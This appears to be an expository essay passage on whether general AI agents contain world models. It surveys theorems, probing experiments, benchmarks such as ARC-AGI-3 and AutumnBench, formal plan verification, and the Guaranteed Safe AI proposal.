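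The agents in this experiment already had explicit world models, which they learned from their random steps and used to plan. The procedure had no access to these models, so the experiment is good evidence that an examiner can recover a model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test the disputed claim that agents trained without a separate model end up with the same information.

### Chance and hidden states

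Real agents rarely see everything that matters, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the agent chooses at random, the argument works only when its failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the examiner's alternatives can achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. With a failure rate below one half, the agent has to favour the more likely alternative whenever their probabilities differ enough. The estimates are less accurate than for an agent that doesn't choose at random: for a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest possible error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

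Cifuentes calls the result for hidden states "somewhat counterintuitive". It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the robot can never tell whether the door is open. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. After its first move, the robot can act at random and will eventually have pushed the closed door as many times as the goal requires. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. The goals also refer to the real state of the door, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has.

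Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. A robot that sees the same thing whatever happens can then do as well as possible without knowing anything about doors. The result might also fail if the agent is penalized for taking too long. The extension is therefore weak evidence about the usual kind of hidden state, where an agent has to push a door and infer from what happens whether it is locked.

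### New goals and new environments

Both papers assume that the environment's rules stay the same while the goals change. A general system also has to cope when the rules change, which takes more knowledge. Suppose a lamp lights up at the same moment that a door opens. To predict what follows a push, the robot only needs to know that the two happen together. If someone disconnects the lamp, the robot needs to know whether the lamp's circuit releases the door or the door switches on the lamp. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model of its environment.

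Some environments are too complex to model in advance. Richens and colleagues expect agents in these environments to need to learn some things while they act, at a speed limited by how fast they can interact with the environment. A general system might therefore enter a new environment without an accurate model and build one as it explores, as the coding agents did for the games in ARC-AGI-3. The system needs a sufficiently accurate model before it can be reliable at long goals there, but the theorem doesn't require it to start with one.

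### Whether the theorem assumes its conclusion

The theorem, as stated, assumes that the agent's failure rate is limited on every composite goal up to a certain depth n. Cifuentes estimates the number of these goals as roughly 2 to the power of 2^(n × states × actions). With only two states, two actions and a depth of 2, this gives 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. An agent that does well on all of these goals obviously knows its environment, so a critic could say that the theorem assumes what it claims to prove.

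The proof uses far fewer goals than the theorem assumes. Cifuentes shows that goals with two sequences are enough, and that the number of such goals needed grows only in proportion to the depth. For the door, the examiner can ask the robot to choose between one push that fails and several pushes in a row that all work. One push fails with probability 0.2, while seven in a row all work with probability 0.21 and eight with probability 0.17. The best possible robot therefore chooses the successes when there are seven pushes and the single failure when there are eight. From this switch alone, the examiner can calculate that a push works with a probability between 0.797 and 0.812.

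This answers the complaint about the number of goals but clarifies another version of the objection. The goals are bets on the same probability that the examiner wants to know, and an agent that always bets well on a probability must have information about it. The proof is still valid, but critics can question whether a general system has to do well on goals like these.

Everyday decisions often have a similar form, but they rarely need much precision. The maintenance robot has to weigh its chance of repairing the machine against its chance of finding an engineer. If the repair would work 90% of the time and the search only 30%, a robot with a very rough idea of both will choose correctly. The examiner gets a precise answer only by trying many dividing lines until the two alternatives are nearly equal.

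The assumption is also stricter than ordinary standards of competence. People can do most kinds of task, but any one person would fail completely at some long goals, and such failures can make the theorem's guarantee worthless. The experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough, but it used a small world with only 20 states.

Even so, the theorem improves on earlier attempts to prove the same thing. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows only that a good controller has a fixed response to each state, and that response can be the same in every state. By that standard, a robot that always pushes would count as a model of the door. The newer theorem at least concerns information that someone could use to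 predict what the door will do.

### Intelligence without representation

Rodney Brooks made the best-known case against world models in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without representation*. He proposed that all intelligent behaviour could come from a loop of sensing and acting, without explicit representations of the world. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the later success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported this view.

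Looking again after every action reduces the need to predict. The robot in the theorem can also look at the door after every push, but this doesn't help it choose between the examiner's alternatives, because it has to choose before it knows how the pushes will turn out.

Brooks's objection is therefore stronger the more decisions an agent can reverse. The maintenance robot loses only some time if it can try the repair first and fetch an engineer when that fails, but if a failed repair would destroy the machine, the robot has to compare the chances beforehand. A general system would face both kinds of decision. It could probably handle a large share of them in Brooks's way, including the immediate goals for which the second theorem requires no model, but not all of them.

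Brooks was also arguing against explicit representations, and the theorem doesn't require any. It can be possible to work out the transition probabilities from an agent's choices even if no part of the agent stores them in a readable form. The theorem counts against the idea that a general agent could do without this information, but it is compatible with Brooks's advice to engineers not to write the model themselves.

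### Containing a model and building one in

Someone who can give the quickest route between any two addresses in a city has enough information to draw a map of it. But this person may not own a map, have learned the streets from one or picture one when giving directions. The theorem supports a similarly limited conclusion about agents. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

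The theorem is therefore evidence that every sufficiently general agent will contain a world model. It does not directly support the claim that developers must train for one on purpose, or that they must build one in as a separate component. LeCun's design does include a separate world model, as one of the six modules described in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*.

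Developers chose model-free methods partly to avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. Richens and colleagues argue that this reason disappears if a general agent has to learn one anyway, so developers might as well build an explicit model that they can inspect and use for planning. These are real advantages, but the argument assumes that learning a model directly is no harder than learning it indirectly. Language models give us reason to doubt this, because they learned to write grammatical sentences by predicting words, without being given a separate component for grammar.

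The same paper describes how a world model could emerge without anyone planning it. An agent that trains on many different tasks can reduce its failures by learning how its environment works, and that knowledge can then help with tasks it never trained on. Developers of language models hope for roughly this result as they train their models on longer and more varied tasks.

LeCun and these developers can therefore both accept the theorem. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that simply scaling up language models will never produce human-level AI. His reason is that their training contains too little of the physical world. The theorem applies however an agent acquired its knowledge, whether from video, text or years of trial and error.

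The theorem also applies to one environment at a time. A language model that reliably completes long software projects must have information about how programs respond to changes, but it need not have any about doors or bottles. If LeCun is right about what text leaves out, such a model could meet the theorem's standard in software and fall far short of it in a kitchen. Its developers would then need data about kitchens, but they might not need a different architecture.

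## Whether today's language models already contain world models

If ordinary training already gives language models adequate world models, developers don't need a separate method for learning them. The theorem on general agents can't settle this, because it covers only agents that do well on a wide range of long goals, and people disagree about whether language models do. Researchers therefore have to test the models directly.

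Text probably teaches a model something about how the world changes. Zhu points out that it is full of actions and their consequences, and that predicting it can train several abilities at once. To continue "She dropped the glass on the tiles and it", a model has to predict the result of an action. To continue "The glass was in pieces because she had", it has to infer the action from the result. To continue "She couldn't reach the glass, so she", it has to choose an action that suits a goal. A model trained on enough such sentences might learn how glasses behave, or only which words tend to follow "dropped".

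Researchers have three main ways to find out which it has learned:

- They can try to read the state of the world out of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input.
- They can check whether its answers all fit one consistent world.
- They can put it in an unfamiliar environment and see whether it works out the rules.

### Reading a board out of a network

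The best-known attempt to read a state out of a network's activations is Othello-GPT, from 2022. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained it on lists of moves and did not give it the board or the rules.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board anyway, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the first network's activations and guesses what is on each square. The probe could recover the board, which shows that the activations contain this information but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations so that the probe would read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. This is good evidence that the network's representation of the board affects the moves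 it predicts.

Othello-GPT may have built its mostly accurate representation of the board from many rules of thumb that don't hold in every game. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel cites evidence that the network learned such rules. One is that square B4 is empty if nobody played there before someone played A4, which is wrong whenever a player takes B4 after A4.

A probe's results also depend on what the researcher looks for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that Othello probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the discs by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. A network's activations may fit several descriptions of the state, and a probe can't show which one the network uses. Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of the leading commercial models,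 so most of the recent evidence comes from how those models behave.

### Good routes from a bad map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave valid routes almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the routes implied, it included streets that don't exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut the networks' accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Working out a detour requires an accurate map of which streets meet, and the networks had apparently learned many routes without learning such a map.

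The group's 2025 work measures this kind of failure more generally. Suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a model is given only lists of its moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the counter on the second square. A model that tracks the counter's position should treat the two lists alike in any new task that depends only on that position.

To test this, Vafa and colleagues randomly label each state, here each square, 0 or 1. They train the model briefly on a few labelled lists, then have it predict labels for new ones. After repeating this with many random labellings, they calculate how often the model predicts the same label for lists that end in the same state, and how often it predicts different labels for lists that end in different states. The table shows what three imaginary models would score if their training lists covered every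 square.

| Model | Same square, same label | Different squares, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the counter | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The ideal score in the last column is 0.5 because two random labels differ half the time.)

Networks trained on problems like this one, and on Othello, showed only a weak tendency to learn new tasks in terms of the true state. Instead, they tended to group positions with the same legal next moves. In the row of five squares, the three middle squares all allow a move in either direction, so a network that predicts legal moves may treat them as the same position. The network must keep some record of the counter's position, or it couldn't predict when the counter will reach the end. But that record may have little influence on how it learns a new task.

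### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had never seen. They compare this to the work of Johannes Kepler, who could predict where a planet would be from the geometry of its orbit but couldn't explain why it moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to many other problems. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

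F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where G is a constant.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law that best matched those predictions. The resulting formula made no physical sense, and other sets of data produced different formulas. The researchers conclude that the network behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

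The network still had a limited world model, without actions, because it predicted how the positions of planets change. It lacked a single mechanism that it could apply to new questions, such as the force on a planet. A general system needs that kind of knowledge more than it needs accurate orbits. In the same experiments, networks that scored better on the consistency test also did better when they trained on new tasks that depended on the state.

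The orbit study is a good reason not to infer from a model's accurate predictions that it understands the mechanism behind them. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, because the network in the study was trained only on coordinates, while a language model has been trained on physics textbooks, can state Newton's law of gravity and can write a program that applies it.

### Simulating a world in words

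A more direct test is to describe a situation and an action to a language model and ask what happens next. Suppose a cook puts a lid on a pan of water on a lit stove. The pan now has a lid, which is a direct result of the action, and the water is a little hotter, which happens by itself. In 2024 Ruoyao Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on both kinds of change in text games. It predicted the direct results better, but was too unreliable to serve as a simulator. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the distinction is still useful.

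*From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models simulate text environments much better after training on records of what happens in them. The trained models kept track of the state over many steps, and agents could use them to check an action before taking it. The benefit depended on how much of the environment's behaviour the records covered. This shows that a language model's architecture can hold a useful world model, but these models were deliberately trained to have one.

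A language model can also know the rules of an environment without applying them reliably. In the Connect Four experiment, the language model did far better when it wrote the rules as a program for a search algorithm than when it chose the moves itself. Much of that advantage came from the search, but the model could not have written a working program without knowing how each move changes the game.

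### Exploring unfamiliar worlds

None of these tests shows whether a model can learn how a new environment works by acting in it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench to test this. The paper gives the example of someone who cooks regularly in the same kitchen and can tell from the steam when a covered pot will be ready, notice when the knives are in a different drawer, and plan several dishes at once. One model of the kitchen supports all three abilities.

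AutumnBench has 43 small grid worlds in which objects move and interact according to hidden rules. A person or an AI model first explores a world with no goal or score, and can restart it at any time. They know what type of task will follow but not the details. They then do one of three tasks:

- Fill in the hidden part of the final frame of a partly hidden recording.
- Report the moment when the world starts to follow different rules.
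- Find a series of actions that produces a given arrangement.

Exploring without a score makes the test harder to pass with a memorised routine, because the tasks require knowledge of how the whole world behaves.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading AI models, and the people did substantially better. The researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they updated their beliefs based on what they saw. If that is right, the models' main weakness was building a world model from new evidence, which is a serious problem for a system that is supposed to be general.

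AI has improved a great deal since then, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in each game an agent gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The agent has to work out which squares form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number needed by people who are also new to the game. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level with no more actions than the human baseline.

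The table gives leading results from 2026 under ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model when the test launched | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the latest from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In spring, the models still seemed to lack something basic. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that both scored below 0.5%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they kept making the same kinds of mistake. By September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the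 median person on 96% of levels.

Part of the remaining gap comes from forgetting, because a model that can't remember what it has found out about a game will play as if it never understood it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that preserves its reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with this kind of software even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup.

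Other coding agents have instead kept track of a game by writing its rules as a program. Zeng and colleagues used this method with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and scored about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. That score is somewhat inflated because they reran the low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

The models had to learn how the games worked during play, because the games were new. That is hard to explain if language models have only memorised fragments of familiar worlds.

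### Whether games can stand for the physical world

Spiegel thinks games like Othello are poor evidence about the physical world because they are made of symbols. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. The list of moves in an Othello game also determines the whole board, while a description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. ARC-AGI-3 and AutumnBench are open to the same objection, since both consist of coloured squares that follow programmed rules.

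Spiegel suspects that language models have reduced knowledge of the world to something like grammar. For example, a person knows that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject the sentence by learning that "the fridge" can't come before "is in the apple", without learning anything about size.

But with 1,000 kinds of object, there are about a million such pairs. A model that represents the size of each object needs only 1,000 sizes and can compare any two objects, including pairs no one has written about. Training might therefore favour representing sizes, which takes less storage and works in more cases. But the taxi networks show that training doesn't always find the compact solution, even when a real map would have been useful. Spiegel's objection is a good reason not to treat success at games as proof of physical knowledge, but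 it doesn't show that the models lack that knowledge.

### Mistakes in seeing

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once, then wrote close variants.

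The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. When one success in four tries was enough, the best five models scored 100%, so they were able to answer these questions but did not do so every time.

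Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Only 24 of the 544 questions are about physical common sense or cause and effect, so the exam is much better evidence of how reliably models interpret images than of how well they predict.

A system can have a perfect world model and still act badly because it has misread the current state. A robot that mistakes a closed door for an open one will walk into it, even if it knows exactly how doors work. Perception errors like this are hard to remove by trying again. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) tested small vision models that read what is on a screen. For one with 4 billion parameters, elements it had misread on earlier screens made up only 36% of what it read but accounted for 93% of its errors on new screens. However, a developer who knows which elements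 cause trouble can train the model on them.

Some mistakes that look like failures of vision may come from a poor model of space. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compared models' first attempts at 387 visual tasks with and without an agent loop, software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. The loop reduced errors about size, distance or fit from 137 to 105, and misidentifications of people and objects from 181 to 147. But errors from mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely changed, falling from 102 to 101. A person looking at a holiday photo of a friend "holding up" the Leaning Tower of Pisa knows that the tower is far behind the friend. Reading the photo correctly requires both good vision and some idea of how three-dimensional scenes produce flat images.

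### Evidence from robots

Robot experiments test physical prediction most directly, but they also test vision and motor control, so it can be hard to tell why a robot fails. When both networks in the Tufts experiment failed with a fourth block, for example, they may have chosen the wrong moves, or the robot may have dropped a block during a long series of moves.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The devices are the more informative result, because they would not have worked if the model had been badly wrong about how their parts behave together. But engineers have precise equations for how circuits behave, and nobody has them for a pile of laundry. A general claim of progress in robotics is weak evidence about how well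 the model would predict what happens when a robot pulls a shirt out of the pile.

### Two readings of the failures

The failures may come from gaps in perception, memory and reliability that developers are closing. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores supports this explanation, as does the large effect of letting models remember their own reasoning. Another explanation is that language models hold many fragments of knowledge that work in familiar conditions and fail when something changes. The taxi and orbit studies support this, though they tested networks trained on a single kind of data.

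Gary Marcus has long argued for the second reading. Before GPT-4 came out, he offered to bet that he and a colleague would need less than a day to find many failures in its physical and causal reasoning. Better scores did not change his mind, because he attributed them to more data about how people use words, not to a model of the world.

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander declined the bet. He agreed that GPT-4 would make such mistakes but didn't think they would prove much. He thinks people don't have clean world models either, only messy patterns of thought that come close to one when they work well. He put Marcus's questions for GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. He also pointed out that people accept absurd events in dreams, and that adults miss obvious errors when they aren't concentrating. Alexander thinks world models may develop gradually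 as a network gets larger and learns deeper patterns, though he put the chance of this at only about 50%.

One child and an obsolete model are weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on the numbers. People have world models and still make silly mistakes, so a silly mistake doesn't prove that a world model is missing. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The best scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that his estimate was, if anything, cautious for text questions.

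His reply is less persuasive if it means that people and language models fail in the same way. *MaRiO* (2026) tested people and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 81 questions that require combining what several observers see from different positions. People got 73.2% right. Gemini failed 10 of the 21 questions that at least one person got wrong (48%), but also 19 of the 60 that every person answered correctly (32%). Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Failing on different questions also matters in practice, because people who work with an AI system expect it to manage whatever they find easy.

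### A test that could separate them

The two readings predict different results when one rule of a familiar environment changes. Suppose someone describes a kitchen to a language model entirely in words, so that errors in interpreting images can't explain its mistakes. The kitchen is ordinary except that the cold tap now runs hot and the hot tap runs cold. The model reads about a few people using the taps, then has to predict what will come out of each one, plan how to wash a greasy pan, and say when the taps must have changed. People answer the same questions. The model also answers equally long questions about a normal kitchen, to show how often it makes mistakes for other reasons.

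If the model's remaining problems are perception and reliability, it should do about as well in the altered kitchen as in the normal one. If it has only fragments of a world model, it should make extra mistakes where the altered rule matters. For example, it might correctly predict that the tap marked "hot" will run cold, then use that tap to wash the pan.

It also matters whether the mistakes are consistent with each other. A person who missed the change would expect hot water from the usual tap in every answer, because their model is outdated but consistent. A system that gives the right temperature in one answer and the wrong one in the next is not using a single model. AutumnBench comes close to this design because it asks several kinds of question about the same world, but its worlds are unfamiliar grids, where a language model has fewer learned expectations to override.

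The test would have to be new and varied, because developers can train models on tasks similar to those in a published test. Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may come from training on similar games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but that test is about inventing new ideas, so it may not help answer this question.

Researchers would also have to run the same test with a robot in a real kitchen. If a model did well on the written test but badly with the robot, they could give it an accurate written description of what the robot's camera sees. If that fixed the problem, the fault was in its perception. If the model chose sensible actions with the description but still predicted that a wet glass would stay in a loose grip, it would lack the kind of physical knowledge that Yann LeCun says text leaves out.

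## What checking and world models add to each other, and what both leave out

Suppose a robot's world model wrongly predicts that a wet glass will stay in a loose grip. A program could check the robot's plan for carrying the glass to the sink, find every step valid, and approve it, even though the glass would end up broken on the floor. The checker would have worked correctly, but it needs information about the effects of each action, and here that information came from a faulty model.

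Outside mathematics, formal checking can't replace a world model, because checking a plan requires one. World models also need checks, because a learned model can be wrong in ways that nobody notices until a plan depends on the error.

### Why checking a plan requires a world model

Researchers in automated planning usually describe actions in a formal language called PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that delivers a package. The description of "drive" lists what must be true beforehand (the truck is in one city, and a road connects it to another) and what changes afterwards (the truck is in the second city). A program called VAL can then check a plan. It starts from the initial state, tests whether each action is allowed, updates the state, and checks whether the goal is true at the end. If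 the truck and the package are both in Paris, and the description connects Paris to London, the plan "load the package, drive to London, unload" passes.

The PDDL description is a hand-made world model, since it takes a state and an action and gives the next state. VAL applies the description exactly but cannot check whether it is accurate, so the plan still passes if a strike has closed the Channel Tunnel.

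*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. For example, a program can confirm that a prescribed dose is below the limit in a table, but it needs a model of the patient's body to work out whether the drug will harm the patient.

One way around this is to carry out the plan and see what happens, much as Rodney Brooks recommended, but this might reveal a flaw only after the plan has broken something. Trying the plan in a simulator is safer, but a simulator is also a world model, and as Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), someone has to write it.

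### Why a world model needs checks

A program can check a prediction by waiting for the event and comparing the two. An agent that acts in the world therefore gets a steady supply of right answers that nobody had to write down, which is rare outside mathematics and programming. But these answers test its world model only on actions the agent has taken.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how this could go wrong in a warehouse. A delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because forklifts never appeared there in its data. Even if the model were very accurate on average, the planner would still choose the one route where its prediction can't be trusted. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly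 concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use. Errors in what the agent observes, remembers or does can also lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates can preserve those errors.

Checks of internal consistency are easier to run because they need no new data, but they show less. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine small games into formal world models, three times each. Each world model had to list the players, states and actions, the probability of each result, and what each player sees. An automatic audit tested whether each world model ran and whether, for example, its probabilities added up to 1. Of the 135 world models, 134 passed, but only 28 had the same structure as the researchers' own version.

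The language models mostly added things that weren't in the game. In a game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 allowed four, although the instructions ruled out inventing bids, and its world model grew to 101 states. A planner using this world model would be solving a different game, however good the planner was.

Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, because two sound models can divide the same situation into states differently, and the comparison penalised that. Djaffal and colleagues also didn't test whether the mismatches led to worse plans. But another of their experiments suggests that a world model's structure can depend on things that shouldn't matter. When they added the name of a country to descriptions of social situations, most of the language models produced world models with a noticeably different structure, though scores on an automatic checklist of expected content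 barely changed.

A world model written as a program avoids the gradual drift of a learned one, and exact checking can confirm that it follows its written rules. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) acknowledges that this moves the remaining error into the rules themselves and the agent's perception of the current state. Both kinds of error may be almost absent in a board game but could be large in a kitchen.

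### How small errors weaken a valid proof

Suppose a verifier proves that a kitchen robot's 50-step plan succeeds with probability 0.99 in the robot's world model. The plan's chance of success in the real kitchen depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

A standard measure of this is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model gives a push a 0.8 probability of opening the door, and the true probability is 0.795, the total variation is 0.005. When there are more than two possible results, an event can include several of them, such as "the door stays shut or the handle breaks".

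Now suppose that the total variation is at most 0.005 for every step, whatever state the robot is in. Each step can then add at most 0.005 to the probability that events depart from the model's predictions. In the worst case, every departure turns a success into a failure, so the guaranteed probability of success is

0.99 − 50 × 0.005 = 0.74

The proof is still valid for the model, but a plan proven to have a 1% chance of failure in the model could fail about a quarter of the time in practice.

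Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly better limit. If each step has an error of at most ε, then over k steps the total error is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For 50 steps and an error of 0.005, this limit is 0.222, which raises the guarantee to 0.768. They also show that no smaller limit holds in every case. A loss of about this size can happen in an ordinary case where all 50 steps are equally reliable. In the model, each step must succeed 99.98% of the time to give 0.99 overall. If the real figure is 99.48%, the whole plan succeeds only 77% of the time.

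The table uses the simpler formula to show how the guarantee depends on the plan's length. In each case the verifier has proved a success rate of 0.99 in the model.

| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.74 | No guarantee |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.0001 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 0.97 |

These guarantees don't predict how well a plan will work. The plan may work as well as the proof suggests if the errors cancel out or don't affect it, but verification can't rely on that without more information about the errors.

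Getting the error per step down to 0.005 is also hard. For a push that works about half the time, an engineer would need roughly 38,000 trials to estimate its probability of success to within 0.005 with 95% confidence, and would then have to repeat this for other actions and states. An agent can also be competent without being that accurate. Under Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent that handles goals 1,001 sub-goals deep with a failure rate of 0.1 may still be off by 0.024 on such a push. If every step has an error that large, even the better formula guarantees only 29% for the 50-step plan.

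Dividing the plan into stages helps if the robot can tell when a stage has failed and try it again. If each of five stages succeeds 94% of the time, the robot completes the job 73% of the time. If it can repeat each failed stage once, and a failure does no lasting damage, it completes the job 98% of the time. Much of the reliability of everyday behaviour probably comes from this kind of recovery rather than from long plans that work the first time. Recovery doesn't help with a step that can't be undone, which is where a proof would be most valuable.

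### Language models that propose and planners that check

The simplest way to combine checking and world models is to use the propose-and-check loop from mathematics, with a planning model in place of the axioms. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as LLM-Modulo, in which VAL checks the language model's plans and separate critics can check other requirements, such as a budget.

At the time, the loop made a large difference. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems in Blocks World, a set of block-stacking problems. With feedback from VAL, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. Asking GPT-4 to check its own answers didn't work nearly as well. In a graph-colouring experiment, self-checking made the results worse, because GPT-4 sometimes produced a correct colouring, rejected it and then gave a wrong one.

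Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models can't plan by themselves. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it is no longer true. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 new planning problems, with no tools, and used VAL only to mark the answers. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner, a winner of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234 with half an hour for each. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that "drive" might become "xqz", Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. (It was much weaker than the planners on some kinds of problem, and it used far more computing power.)

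Language models have therefore taken over much of the search that people once thought only a symbolic planner could do. They still need a world model, because every problem in the experiment came with a complete and correct one written by people. In *SokoBench* (2026), too, people had already written and verified the rules for how boxes move before a language model translated a box-pushing puzzle into a formal problem for a planner.

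VAL can also provide rewards for training. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses it this way so that a model learns to write plans that work instead of plans that resemble its examples. This extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to any field with a formal description of its actions. But the rewards are only as accurate as that description. If the description of the truck problems omitted a toll road, a network trained on them would learn to avoid a road it could use.

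### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of checking to powerful AI systems. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world.
- A specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

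For example, a laboratory might use AI to design DNA sequences. The specification would forbid sequences that could help make a pathogen, and the world model would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The verifier would reject a sequence unless it could show that the risk was below a set limit.

The proposal needs a model only of whatever the specification mentions, which partly answers the objection that nobody has an adequate model of the physical or social world. People have built such models for aircraft controllers, and for self-driving cars in known conditions. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing one by hand may be impossible for a system that deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, and point out that such a model would itself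 be a general AI.

The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal suggests modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, without saying how likely each one is, and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. This set is hard to choose. If a self-driving car's model assumes that pedestrians never run into the road, the proof will not cover a child chasing a ball. But if the model allows pedestrians to do anything physically possible, the car may be provably safe near a pavement only if it hardly moves. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's authors, a reader asks how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set certain to include everything people might do. It is hard to imagine what that set would look like for a chatbot that could persuade or manipulate its users.

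Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee gets weaker when the model is less reliable. The guarantee then stays accurate but may be too weak to be useful, as in the 50-step plan.

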